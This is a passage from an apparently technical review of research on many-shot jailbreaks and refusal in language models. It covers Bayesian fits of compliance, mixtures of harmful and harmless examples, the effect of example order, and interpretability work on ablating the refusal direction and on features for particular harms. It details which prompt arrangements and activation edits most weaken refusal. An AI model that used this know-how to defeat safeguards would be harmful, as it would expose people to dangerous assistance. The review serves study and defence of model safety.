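Steering enters as a shift in the starting point. To get a steering direction, Bigelow and colleagues subtracted the model's average activations for answers that don't fit the persona from those for answers that do. They then added $m$ times this direction to the activations in one layer. If the model represents the persona along a straight line in its activations, each unit of steering should change the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the prompt says. The full formula is

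$$P(\text{persona answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}, \qquad L = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the prior log-odds, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence. Setting $L$ to zero gives the number of examples at which the two hypotheses are equally likely:

$$N^{*} = \left(-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the model's prior and examples as evidence, but the formula only adds the two. It would predict the same behaviour if steering's constant contribution were called extra evidence. The good fit is therefore stronger support for adding the two effects than for calling one a prior and the other evidence.

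### A worked example

Suppose the model starts at log-odds of −6 and $N$ examples add $\sqrt{N}$ (so $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$). The last column includes a further +2 from steering.

| Examples | Log-odds | Persona answer (%) | With steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 16 | −2 | 12 | 50 |
| 36 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| 64 | 2 | 88 | 98 |

Steering moves the halfway point from 36 examples to 16. It always adds 2 to the log-odds, but this raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points with no examples and by 38 points with 16. Steering would therefore seem to do almost nothing if it were tested only on prompts with no examples.

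Lowering the prior $b$ from −6 to −12 raises the halfway point from 36 examples to 144, because the evidence grows only with the square root of $N$. But as long as $\gamma$ is positive, some number of examples will always be enough to overcome the prior. In these terms, the training that Anil and colleagues studied mostly changed $b$, while Ackerman and Panickssery's training also seems to have reduced $\gamma$.

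The formula differs from the power law. In the worked example, the surprise at a persona answer falls by a factor of 17 between 16 and 64 examples, and by a factor of about 2,800 between 64 and 256. Under a power law with $K = 0$, these factors would be equal, because the number of examples quadruples in both steps. The formula and the power law can still be compatible, since Anil and colleagues averaged over many requests, and a few requests for which surprise falls slowly can keep the average high after the surprise for the others has almost vanished.

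### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The five personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. The answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model couldn't succeed by learning to always answer "yes".

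The prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples. At each combination of example count and steering strength, the researchers drew 100 random prompts and averaged the probability of the persona answer. They fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the resulting 725 averages for each persona and model. To test the fit, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and predicted the results at those strengths from the remaining data.

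Averaged over the five personas, the formula's predictions correlated with results at 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the halfway point $N^*$, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97, respectively. The predictions also correlated with results at 0.98 for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, though it began to match a persona after only a few examples.

These numbers are impressive for a formula with four adjustable parameters, but it is easy to read too much into them. The researchers fitted the formula using every example count, and most of the steering strengths they left out lay between ones they had used. So the test shows that the formula can fill gaps between measurements that vary smoothly. Predicting what happens at 1,000 examples from results at 30 would be harder. Many of the averages are also near 0% or 100%, and any curve that rises in about the right place will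 correlate well with those.

Averaging over 100 prompts can also make sudden switches on single prompts look gradual, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than raw results.

The additivity no longer holds when steering is too strong. Outside a moderate range, which differed between personas, the answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no, even after many examples. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

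Two further tests with Llama-3.1-8B applied the formula to more than unwelcome personas. For traits that the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87. For a task where the examples used the wrong labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, the correlation was 0.96, and the model needed many more examples to adopt those labels.

### Could another rule produce the same rise?

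Compliance that grows with the number of examples looks like the result of a sum, but the other two rules can produce similar growth. Consider a model that follows only the single most persuasive example. If each example has a 1.9% chance of being persuasive enough, the model complies half the time after 36 examples, just as in the worked example. However, it would comply 27% of the time after 16 examples and 71% after 64, while the Bayesian formula, which sums the evidence, starts more slowly, at 12%, and then rises faster, to 88%.

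Readers need the actual rates to see that difference. Charts of these experiments usually compress the horizontal axis, for instance by giving each doubling of the number of examples the same width, which makes the lucky-draw curve S-shaped too.

Averaging can also make compliance rise with the number of examples, if the average includes the request. With one request that scores +6 for harm and examples that score −1 each, the average is +6 with no examples, −0.36 with 10 and −0.93 with 100. It levels off just above −1, whereas a sum keeps falling. The sigmoid makes the two hard to tell apart from behaviour, because once a model gives the persona answer nearly every time, further increases in the log-odds barely change how often it does so. The difference is easiest to look for in the range where the model gives the persona answer less than half the time.

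None of these versions accounts for the kind of example used, which clearly matters. Single-topic examples failed in the 2024 experiments, and *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) found that harmful and harmless examples are not interchangeable.

### From persona answers to harmful requests

Most of the data behind the Bayesian formula are yes-or-no answers about personality, such as whether the model would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. Answering yes doesn't help anyone do harm, and answering no isn't a refusal. The steering directions also track personas rather than harmfulness or refusal, and steering refusal itself is a separate experiment. We therefore need studies that used harmful requests to tell whether the formula describes refusal.

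In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested harmful requests preceded by example exchanges, along with persona questions and reasoning tests. They studied seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. In their version of the Bayesian formula, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, as in a plain sum. The formula fitted the results about as well as three other curves, two of them power laws. Average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. A logistic curve with no Bayesian derivation had the lowest average error. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models reason in a Bayesian way.

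They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. According to the fitted formula, tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still raised the posterior to its maximum. This agrees with the 2024 finding that training changes the intercept but not the slope.

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 1 to 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They plotted the activations on two axes that separate ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones. With one example, the activations lay among those of harmful requests. They moved steadily toward the harmless side as examples were added and had reached it by 16.

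The whole cluster of points moved together, which is the best evidence here against the idea that a single persuasive example causes the model to comply. If that were the cause, the points should have split into two groups, with more and more of them crossing to the harmless side. But the drift could partly reflect the length of the conversation before the request rather than its harmful content. A comparison with the same number of harmless exchanges would separate the two effects. Llama's rate of harmful answers also peaked at 63.5%, even with far more than 16 examples, so crossing to the harmless side didn't guarantee compliance.

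Chen and colleagues explain the drift differently from Bigelow and colleagues, arguing that reading harmful examples has much the same effect on the model as briefly training it on them. Both accounts predict a gradual shift, so the drift isn't evidence for one over the other. However, the formula for the shift averages the effects of the examples. An average of similar effects doesn't grow as examples are added, so something else in the formula would have to grow to explain the drift.

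Another of their experiments counts against any sum that ignores order. They added one exchange in which an assistant refuses a harmful request to a prompt with 32 harmful examples. The table shows how often Llama then gave a harmful answer to requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection:

| Position of the refusal | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5 |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0 |
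| Among the harmful examples | 42.5 |
| After the real request | 4.2 |

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, one contrary example cancels one of the others, wherever it appears. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, as in the worked example, one contrary example would lower the rate from 63.5% to about 57%. That is close to the result for a refusal at the beginning but far from the other two results.

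The 4.2% is hard to interpret because the refusal came after the real request. The prompt therefore ended with the assistant turning down a different question, and the model may have been continuing from there. In the first two positions the refusal came before the request, so the drop from 58.0% to 42.5% is cleaner evidence that later examples count for more. Anil and colleagues had seen something similar in Claude 2.0. Placing refusals before 205 harmful examples reduced harmful answers only from 61% to 54%, while written warnings both before and after the examples reduced them to 2%.

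### Resistance in newer models

Models larger and newer than Llama-3.1-8B resist these prompts better, but Chen and colleagues still found an effect in models from 2024 and 2025. With 256 examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 10.7% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 12.1%, and both rates had risen with the number of examples. How quickly the rates rose is less certain, because the paper gives 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B at 32 examples in one place and at 256 in another.

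There is little direct evidence about the models of 2026. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that prompts with 256 examples never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's safety filters blocked those prompts before the model could answer, so the result does not show how the examples would have affected the model's own decision.

Broader tests also don't show whether a long run of examples still changes how the model underneath a company's safeguards responds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI tried, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The ranking covers each company's safeguards as a whole rather than the model alone.

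## Harmful and harmless examples mixed in known proportions

If every example in a prompt shows an assistant helping with something dangerous, a model might infer that this assistant answers dangerous questions, or only that it always helps. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), Dai and Patel separated these two possibilities by mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, in which an assistant answers an ordinary question, and controlling the number of each. Both kinds show an assistant complying, so the results concern how models combine encouragement to comply rather than signs of harm.

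### Three hypotheses

Dai and Patel set three hypotheses against each other:

- Only the total number of examples counts. The model learns that the assistant helps, whatever the question.
- Only the harmful examples count. The model already answers harmless questions, so further examples of this tell it nothing new.
- Both kinds count, but differently. Harmless examples may add to the effect of the harmful ones (*amplification*) or reduce it (*dilution*).

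A sum can produce any of these results, depending on how a harmless example scores. If it scores the same as a harmful one, only the total number of examples matters. If it scores zero, only the number of harmful examples matters. A positive score lower than a harmful example's gives amplification, and a negative score gives dilution. An average also predicts dilution. A maximum over fixed scores predicts that adding harmless examples changes nothing, so it is hard to distinguish from the second hypothesis.

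### The experiment

The study used four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-oss-20b and OLMo-3.1-32B. Each conversation began with 4 to 128 examples, presented as earlier turns, and 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them were harmful. The harmless examples came before the harmful ones, except in tests of the effect of order. A version of GPT-oss-20b with its refusals removed wrote the answers in both kinds of example.

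Each prompt ended with one of 1,404 harmful requests from three public collections. The researchers ran every request twice with different random examples, which gave 2,808 replies per setting. A classifier called WildGuard judged whether each reply was a refusal. All other replies counted as compliance, including confused or useless answers, and the researchers used no second judge to check how much this affected the results.

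In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance generally rose with the share of examples that were harmful. Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance depends only on the total number of examples, so the harmful share should make no difference at a fixed total. A chi-squared test, which checks whether several rates differ by more than chance would explain, rejected this hypothesis for all three models at every total from 4 to 128.

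The wording of the harmless examples made little difference to these three models. The main experiments took harmless requests from ordinary chats. The trends were the same when the researchers used requests that only sound dangerous, or harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, such as instructions for building a PC instead of a bomb. The models were evidently responding to whether the example requests were really harmful, and not just to their vocabulary or sentence structure.

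GPT-oss-20b seldom complied at any setting. When the harmless examples came from ordinary chats, its compliance rate differed significantly between harmful shares at some totals, including the three largest. With the rewrites, the differences were not significant at any total. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish the two kinds of example, but for GPT-oss-20b that conclusion depends on which harmless examples they used.

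### How much the harmless examples matter

To choose between the remaining two hypotheses, the researchers fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{comply})}{1-P(\text{comply})} = b_0 + b_1\log(N_h+1) + b_2\log(N_b+1),$$

where $N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. If only harmful examples count, $b_2$ is zero. A positive $b_2$ means amplification and a negative one means dilution.

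Because of the logarithm, each additional example has less effect than the one before. Every doubling of $N_b+1$ changes the log-odds by the same amount, so adding the first harmless example has the same effect as increasing the number from 31 to 63. With natural logarithms, 31 harmless examples change the log-odds by $b_2 \times \log 32$, or about $3.47\,b_2$. For Llama this is −0.62, which would lower a compliance rate of 50% to 35%.

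| Model | Compliance with no examples (%) | $b_2$ | What 31 harmless examples do to a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8 | −0.178 | Falls to 35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4 | −0.201 | Falls to 33% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7 | −0.012 (not significant) | No clear change |
| GPT-oss-20b | 10.3 | +0.032 | Rises to 53% |

Llama and Gemma show dilution, which a maximum over fixed scores can't explain. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless examples reinforce a "helpful and harmless" persona in these models. The true effect may be larger than the table shows, because the harmless examples always came first in this test, farthest from the request, and more distant examples had less influence.

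OLMo's $b_2$ is not significant, but its value and p-value imply a narrow 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.026 to +0.003. Adding 31 harmless examples would therefore change a 50% rate to between about 48% and 50%. For practical purposes, only the harmful examples had an effect. Either a sum in which harmless examples score zero or a maximum would produce this result.

The amplification in GPT-oss-20b is statistically significant but tiny. If compliance started at a realistic 10.3% instead of 50%, 31 harmless examples would raise it to only about 11.4%. The researchers guess that the developer trained the model to resist runs of harmful examples but not mixtures of harmful and harmless ones.

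No published study seems to have repeated this experiment on the same models. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that harmless examples made Llama models give harmful replies at least as often as harmful examples did, but their prompts also began with an instruction to ignore all safety rules. The four models Dai and Patel tested are open and have at most about 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models could behave differently.

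### Dilution or evidence against complying

The harmless examples might only weaken the influence of the harmful ones, in which case compliance would fall no lower than its level without any examples. Or they might count as evidence against complying, which could push compliance below that level.

With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied about 23% of the time, 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. With 32 of each, it complied 7 points more often than with no examples, and with 48 harmful and 16 harmless, 17 points more often. If the model averaged the scores of the examples and the request, compliance could fall this low only if harmless examples counted against complying even more strongly than the harmful request does. If it summed them, a small negative score for each harmless example would be enough.

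A simpler possibility is that a conversation of 64 exchanges makes Llama refuse more, whatever the exchanges contain. Long padding had that effect on GPT-4.1-nano. Testing Llama with 64 exchanges of meaningless text would show how much of the drop comes from length.

Llama's rates also show that harmful examples affect compliance much more than harmless ones. The paper gives $b_2$ but not $b_1$. The three rates above imply that $b_1$ is roughly 1, more than five times the size of $b_2$. If compliance depended only on the ratio of harmful to harmless examples, the two coefficients would be about equal in size, with opposite signs. The formula should be applied with caution, though, because with these values it predicts that Llama would comply less than 10% of the time with no examples, but the actual rate is 33.8%.

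Gemma seems closer to averaging the examples. If a model averaged only the examples, the gap between its results at low and high harmful shares would be the same with 4 examples as with 128. The chi-squared statistic roughly measures that gap, and it is comparable across totals because each test covered the same number of replies. Gemma's p-values imply a statistic of about 206 with 4 examples, 730 with 8 and 1,095 with 16. With more than 16, it stays between about 1,025 and 1,060.

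An average over the examples alone can't explain the early rise. An average that also includes the request fits better because it levels off as examples accumulate. But a sum could also level off if some requests are so alarming that Gemma refuses them no matter how many examples come first, or if only the most recent examples have much influence.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, propose a formula that makes it easier to test a sum against an average. They studied models that process images as well as text, and treated examples as evidence about whether the model is in a harmful or a safe mode. With $k$ examples, of which a share $r$ is harmful, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

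$$L = L_0 + k\left[r\alpha - (1-r)\beta\right],$$

where $L_0$ is the starting point, $\alpha$ the average evidence from a harmful example and $\beta$ the average evidence against the harmful mode from a harmless one.

The bracket is zero when $r = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. A longer prompt makes the model less safe when the harmful share is above this dividing line, and safer when it is below. For example, if a harmful example carries twice as much evidence as a harmless one, the dividing line is one third. If the model averaged over the examples, length would make no difference at any share. With 64 examples, Llama's dividing line seems to lie between 25% and 50%. A direct test would hold the share at 25% and check whether compliance keeps falling as the number of examples grows.

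Zhang, Mistry and colleagues report that their predictions held in several models, but their study is not a replication. Their safe examples can include refusals of harmful requests, which are much more direct evidence against complying than answers to ordinary questions. Their formula also assumes that harmless examples always count against the harmful mode, which doesn't fit OLMo or GPT-oss-20b.

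### The effect of training

OLMo's developer publishes versions of the model from successive stages of training, so Dai and Patel could check where its insensitivity to harmless examples came from. The first stage was *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate good answers. The second was *preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely than the worse. The last was *reinforcement learning*, which rewards answers that pass a check by software.

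After supervised fine-tuning, $b_2$ was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples would raise a 50% compliance rate to about 58%. The model apparently generalised to some extent from ordinary helpfulness to helping with any request. After preference optimisation, $b_2$ was −0.011, not significantly different from zero, and reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

The paper's abstract calls preference optimisation "the critical training stage". The evidence shows when the change happened in one model, but not what caused it. Preference optimisation differs from supervised fine-tuning in both data and method. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developer's report on the model family, this stage was mainly meant to improve the model's abilities, though its data included some safety prompts. Either the comparison of good and bad answers or the safety prompts could have taught the model to treat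 harmful requests separately.

The change also does not mean that the model became safer overall. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured unsafe answers at each training stage in smaller, 7-billion-parameter models of the same family. Preference optimisation increased unsafe answers in both the ordinary assistant and the version that reasons before answering. Reinforcement learning then reduced them on one of two tests, but neither finished model was as safe as the ordinary assistant had been after supervised fine-tuning.

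### The order of the examples

With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, Dai and Patel tried five arrangements: harmful examples last, first, in the middle, alternating with harmless ones, and in random order. Llama, Gemma and OLMo complied most when the harmful examples came last, less when the order was alternating or random, and least when the harmful examples came first or in the middle. The gap between the highest and lowest compliance rates was about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. The examples had little effect on GPT-oss-20b in any order.

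The effect was also strong with fewer harmful examples. When 16 of the 64 examples were harmful, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time if they came last and 22% to 32% of the time in the other arrangements. It complied 22.4% of the time without any examples, so the 16 harmful examples made almost no difference in the least effective arrangement.

With 48 harmful examples, alternating them with harmless ones worked slightly better on Gemma than putting them last (72.5% against 68.3%). However, the harmless examples ran out halfway through the "alternating" prompt, so it ended with 32 harmful examples in a row. The result is therefore probably not a real exception.

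The maximum, average and sum of the examples' scores all ignore order, so none of them can explain these differences, whatever the scores are. The model must either weight examples by position or process later examples differently depending on earlier ones.

The same problem affects the Bayesian account of many-example prompts, in which the evidence from each example adds up. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that an ideal Bayesian reasoner ignores order when the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. The proof doesn't cover a source that changes over time, and a conversation may be one. An assistant that used to answer only harmless questions and has lately begun to answer dangerous ones is more likely to answer the next dangerous one than an assistant with the opposite history. A reasoner who allowed for such changes would give recent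 examples more weight. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) make the related point that order effects measure how far a model departs from the Bayesian ideal and don't refute the account outright.

A running total that gradually fades does not fit these results either. Suppose each example counts 5% less than the one after it. The combined weight of 32 harmful examples among 64 is then 16.1 if they come last, 7.1 in the middle and 3.1 at the beginning. But harmful examples in the middle and at the beginning were almost equally ineffective. Faster fading would make both weights negligible, but it would also remove the effect of harmless examples placed before as many as 32 harmful ones, and those harmless examples lowered compliance in Llama and Gemma.

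Weights that are high at the end, low in the middle and slightly raised at the start would fit better. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, found this pattern in a task unrelated to harm. They showed seven models one letter per turn, usually 40 in all, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often, so every letter should count equally. When the models answered directly, the last letters had by far the most influence, the first had a little and the middle ones had hardly any. Reasoning before the answer made the weights almost equal. The models did badly at the task without reasoning, so models may favor recent items when they can't keep a proper total.

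*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a possible mechanism, again with harmless examples. The attention heads that read the examples score later ones as more relevant, which would give the last example about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. Other heads largely cancel this bias, so on average the order doesn't affect the model's answer. When the researchers disabled 24 of the cancelling heads, the model tended to answer with whichever label it had seen last. Weaker cancelling for harmful examples would produce the order effect that Dai and Patel found, but nobody has looked for these heads in a refusal experiment.

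### Copying the format of the examples

Dai and Patel also tested whether a model that refuses still follows the examples in other ways. They used 64 examples, half of them harmful, and began every example answer with the same phrase, either the neutral "Answer:" or the cooperative "Sure I can help with that!". They then counted how often the model's own reply began with that phrase.

Llama copied the examples' format even when it refused. Among its refusals, 86.9% began with "Answer:" when the examples did, and 51.5% began with "Sure I can help with that!" OLMo did the same less often. Gemma used the cooperative opening in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. GPT-oss-20b gave a standard refusal and copied almost nothing.

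The researchers conclude that refusal works differently in Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, a decision to refuse overrides everything the model has picked up from the examples. In Llama, whether to comply and how to begin the response are separate decisions. The best evidence for this is that, with 16 harmful examples out of 64, Llama complied less than it did without examples but still copied the neutral opening almost as often as ever.

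The evidence that refusal overrides copying is weaker for Gemma. A refusal that begins "Sure I can help with that!" contradicts itself, so a model might avoid it just to stay coherent. The neutral opening doesn't have this problem, but Gemma copied it in at most 2.9% of its replies, so there was almost no copying for a refusal to override.

The opening may also influence the decision instead of following from it. A reply that begins with "Sure" may be more likely to go on to comply. Adding the cooperative opening to the examples raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious.

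An override would mean that Gemma's refusal is determined before it writes its first word, while Llama can write a cooperative opening and still refuse. The study measured only finished replies, so it can't show when refusal is determined in either model. Measuring activations at the template tokens, before the reply begins, would show whether both models already contain a refusal signal, including when Llama goes on to write "Sure".

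## Where the refusal signal gathers inside the model

A model's activations show signs of a coming refusal before it produces the first word of its reply. Researchers can measure, remove or add these signs, and have used such tests to work out much of how an alarming word leads to a refusal.

### Finding and removing the refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that they could largely switch off refusal in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, by erasing a single direction from the activations. To find it, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations $x$ at each template token after the instruction, in every layer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

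$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} x \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} x.$$

This *difference of means* gives one candidate direction for each token position and layer. The researchers kept the candidate that best prevented refusal when removed and best caused refusal when added, without changing much else.

To remove the direction, they applied

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x)$$

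at every token and in every layer, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. If the activations were just two numbers, (3, 4), and $\hat{r}$ were (1, 0), this would leave (0, 4). To add the direction, they added $r$ at every token in one layer. Removal made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse, and addition made them refuse harmless ones.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their results on HarmBench are less clear-cut. This table gives the percentage of harmful requests that six of the models fulfilled:

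| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With their usual system prompt, the Llama-2 models seldom gave harmful answers, even with the refusal direction removed. The prompt contains safety guidelines, but further tests suggest that its content doesn't fully explain the prompt's effect. So something besides this direction can keep a model from giving a harmful answer.

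### Many kinds of refusal

A model may also refuse a request because it is incomplete, because it asks for something the model can't do, or because it treats the model as a person. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost unrelated.

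Steering along the different directions nevertheless had similar effects. The researchers chose 200 test prompts so that each unmodified model refused half of those it should refuse and half of the harmless ones. Steering along any of the directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on Qwen and a weaker effect than the others on Llama. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models worded their refusals. With one direction, for example, the model stressed that it isn't human.

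When steering makes a model refuse nearly everything, researchers can't tell whether one direction affects some requests more than another direction does. Joad and colleagues report that the directions for refusals unrelated to safety needed slightly more steering to reach that level of refusal.

Removing the direction for any one kind of refusal reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals and 39% of Llama's, while in Qwen the figure ranged from 1% to 74%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. The paper also states that removing the main safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. This is hard to reconcile with its table, where removing that direction reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals.

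The mixed direction works, which suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a component. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from four collections, so their direction may also mostly capture what many refusals have in common.

Signs of different harms could add up in a shared component, so a mild sign of violence and a mild sign of fraud might together cause a refusal that neither would cause alone. Joad and colleagues didn't test this, because they steered along one direction at a time. A simple test would be to add two directions at once, each too weak to cause a refusal alone.

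### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so the difference between its mean activations on the two groups can mix up harmfulness and refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by including harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

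Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token, with the complete instruction available to the model at both. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations were closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for harmless requests it answered at the last template token. Harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern. They conclude that the model represents harmfulness at the first position and its decision to refuse or comply at the second.

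Steering models along a harmfulness direction computed at the end of the instruction made them refuse harmless requests, as steering along the refusal direction does. Refusals alone therefore can't show that the two directions differ.

To separate the two, the researchers devised a *reply-inversion test*. They put the request in a sentence about what the user wants, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Judging a request harmful now requires a word that sounds like agreement. The slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

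| Request | No steering | Steering by harmfulness | Steering towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (towards harmful) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (towards harmless) | No |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether the request was harmful, both from no to yes and from yes to no. This is good causal evidence that the direction affects the judgment of harm and doesn't just trigger an apology.

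The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because the test doesn't establish that steering along it leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. Steering changed the answer about the bomb from the correct "Certainly" to "No", so it seems to push the model towards negative words. The same push could have hidden any increase in how harmful the model judged the cake request to be.

Readers raised a related objection to the word "refusal", since a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction mostly makes the model produce words it uses for refusing, which may be shallower than deciding to decline. They expected mixed results if the prompt didn't ask for one of the two words. It remains unclear whether these models represent declining separately from the words they use to do it.

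The choice of token is another possible problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed harmfulness directions at the end of the instruction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the readings along the direction depended on which token ended the instruction. This could happen if, say, more of the harmless instructions end with a full stop. Such a difference could distort a comparison based only on reading activations, though punctuation alone is unlikely to explain why steering turns "No" into "Certainly".

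How much the two directions differ also depends on the layer. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and furthest apart in the late layers.

### Features for particular harms

A direction averages over many requests, so it doesn't show which parts of a request matter. For more detail, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of *features*, only a few of which are active at any token. They can work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

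In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues used this method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harm, such as fraud and physical harm, they looked for features that affect refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers called these refusal features and the rest harm features. One harm feature for risky behaviour responded to the word "overdosing".

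To test whether harm features activate refusal features, researchers multiplied the activations of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the template tokens. The refusal features became 48% weaker in Gemma and 51% weaker in Llama. Changing random sets of features, with each set a hundred times larger than the harm set, weakened them by 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot", fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, but by no more than 0.06 with the random sets.

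This shows that harm features help activate refusal features, but it doesn't show where the effect starts. The researchers changed the harm features at every token, including the template tokens, where some harm features are also active, so the effect may have started there instead of travelling from an alarming word earlier in the prompt.

Yeo and colleagues searched only among features similar to the refusal direction, so they could have missed others that affect refusal. Their refusal direction for Llama came from layer 11, close to where Chua and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal most alike, so steering along it may change both.

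### Why refusal features peak at the template tokens

Refusal features were strongest at the template tokens. Yeo and colleagues note that Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic had earlier reported a similar result. One explanation is that safety training always uses the template, so the model learns to prepare its decision at the tokens just before the reply.

When Yeo and colleagues deleted these tokens, both models refused much less often. Zhao and colleagues also saw refusals disappear without the closing template token. But a chat model rarely sees a request without its template, and it may fail to refuse because it treats the request as a passage to continue. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the unfamiliar input caused the drop in refusals, and that missing refusal features weren't necessarily responsible.

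They also found that the refusal features were much weaker in prompts without the template tokens. This is unsurprising, because those tokens are where the features are strongest. A cleaner test would keep the tokens and change only the information that reaches them.

### How context weakens the signal

Yeo and colleagues also studied harmful requests reworded to look harmless. They compared each one with a plainly harmful version that the model refused. When the reworded request got a harmful answer, the refusal features were 73% weaker than with the plain version in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. When it didn't, they were only 18% weaker in Gemma and 10% weaker in Llama.

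In Llama, the successful rewordings weakened the harm features by just 10%. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In Gemma, the rewordings weakened the harm features by 49%, so the model may also have represented these requests as less harmful.

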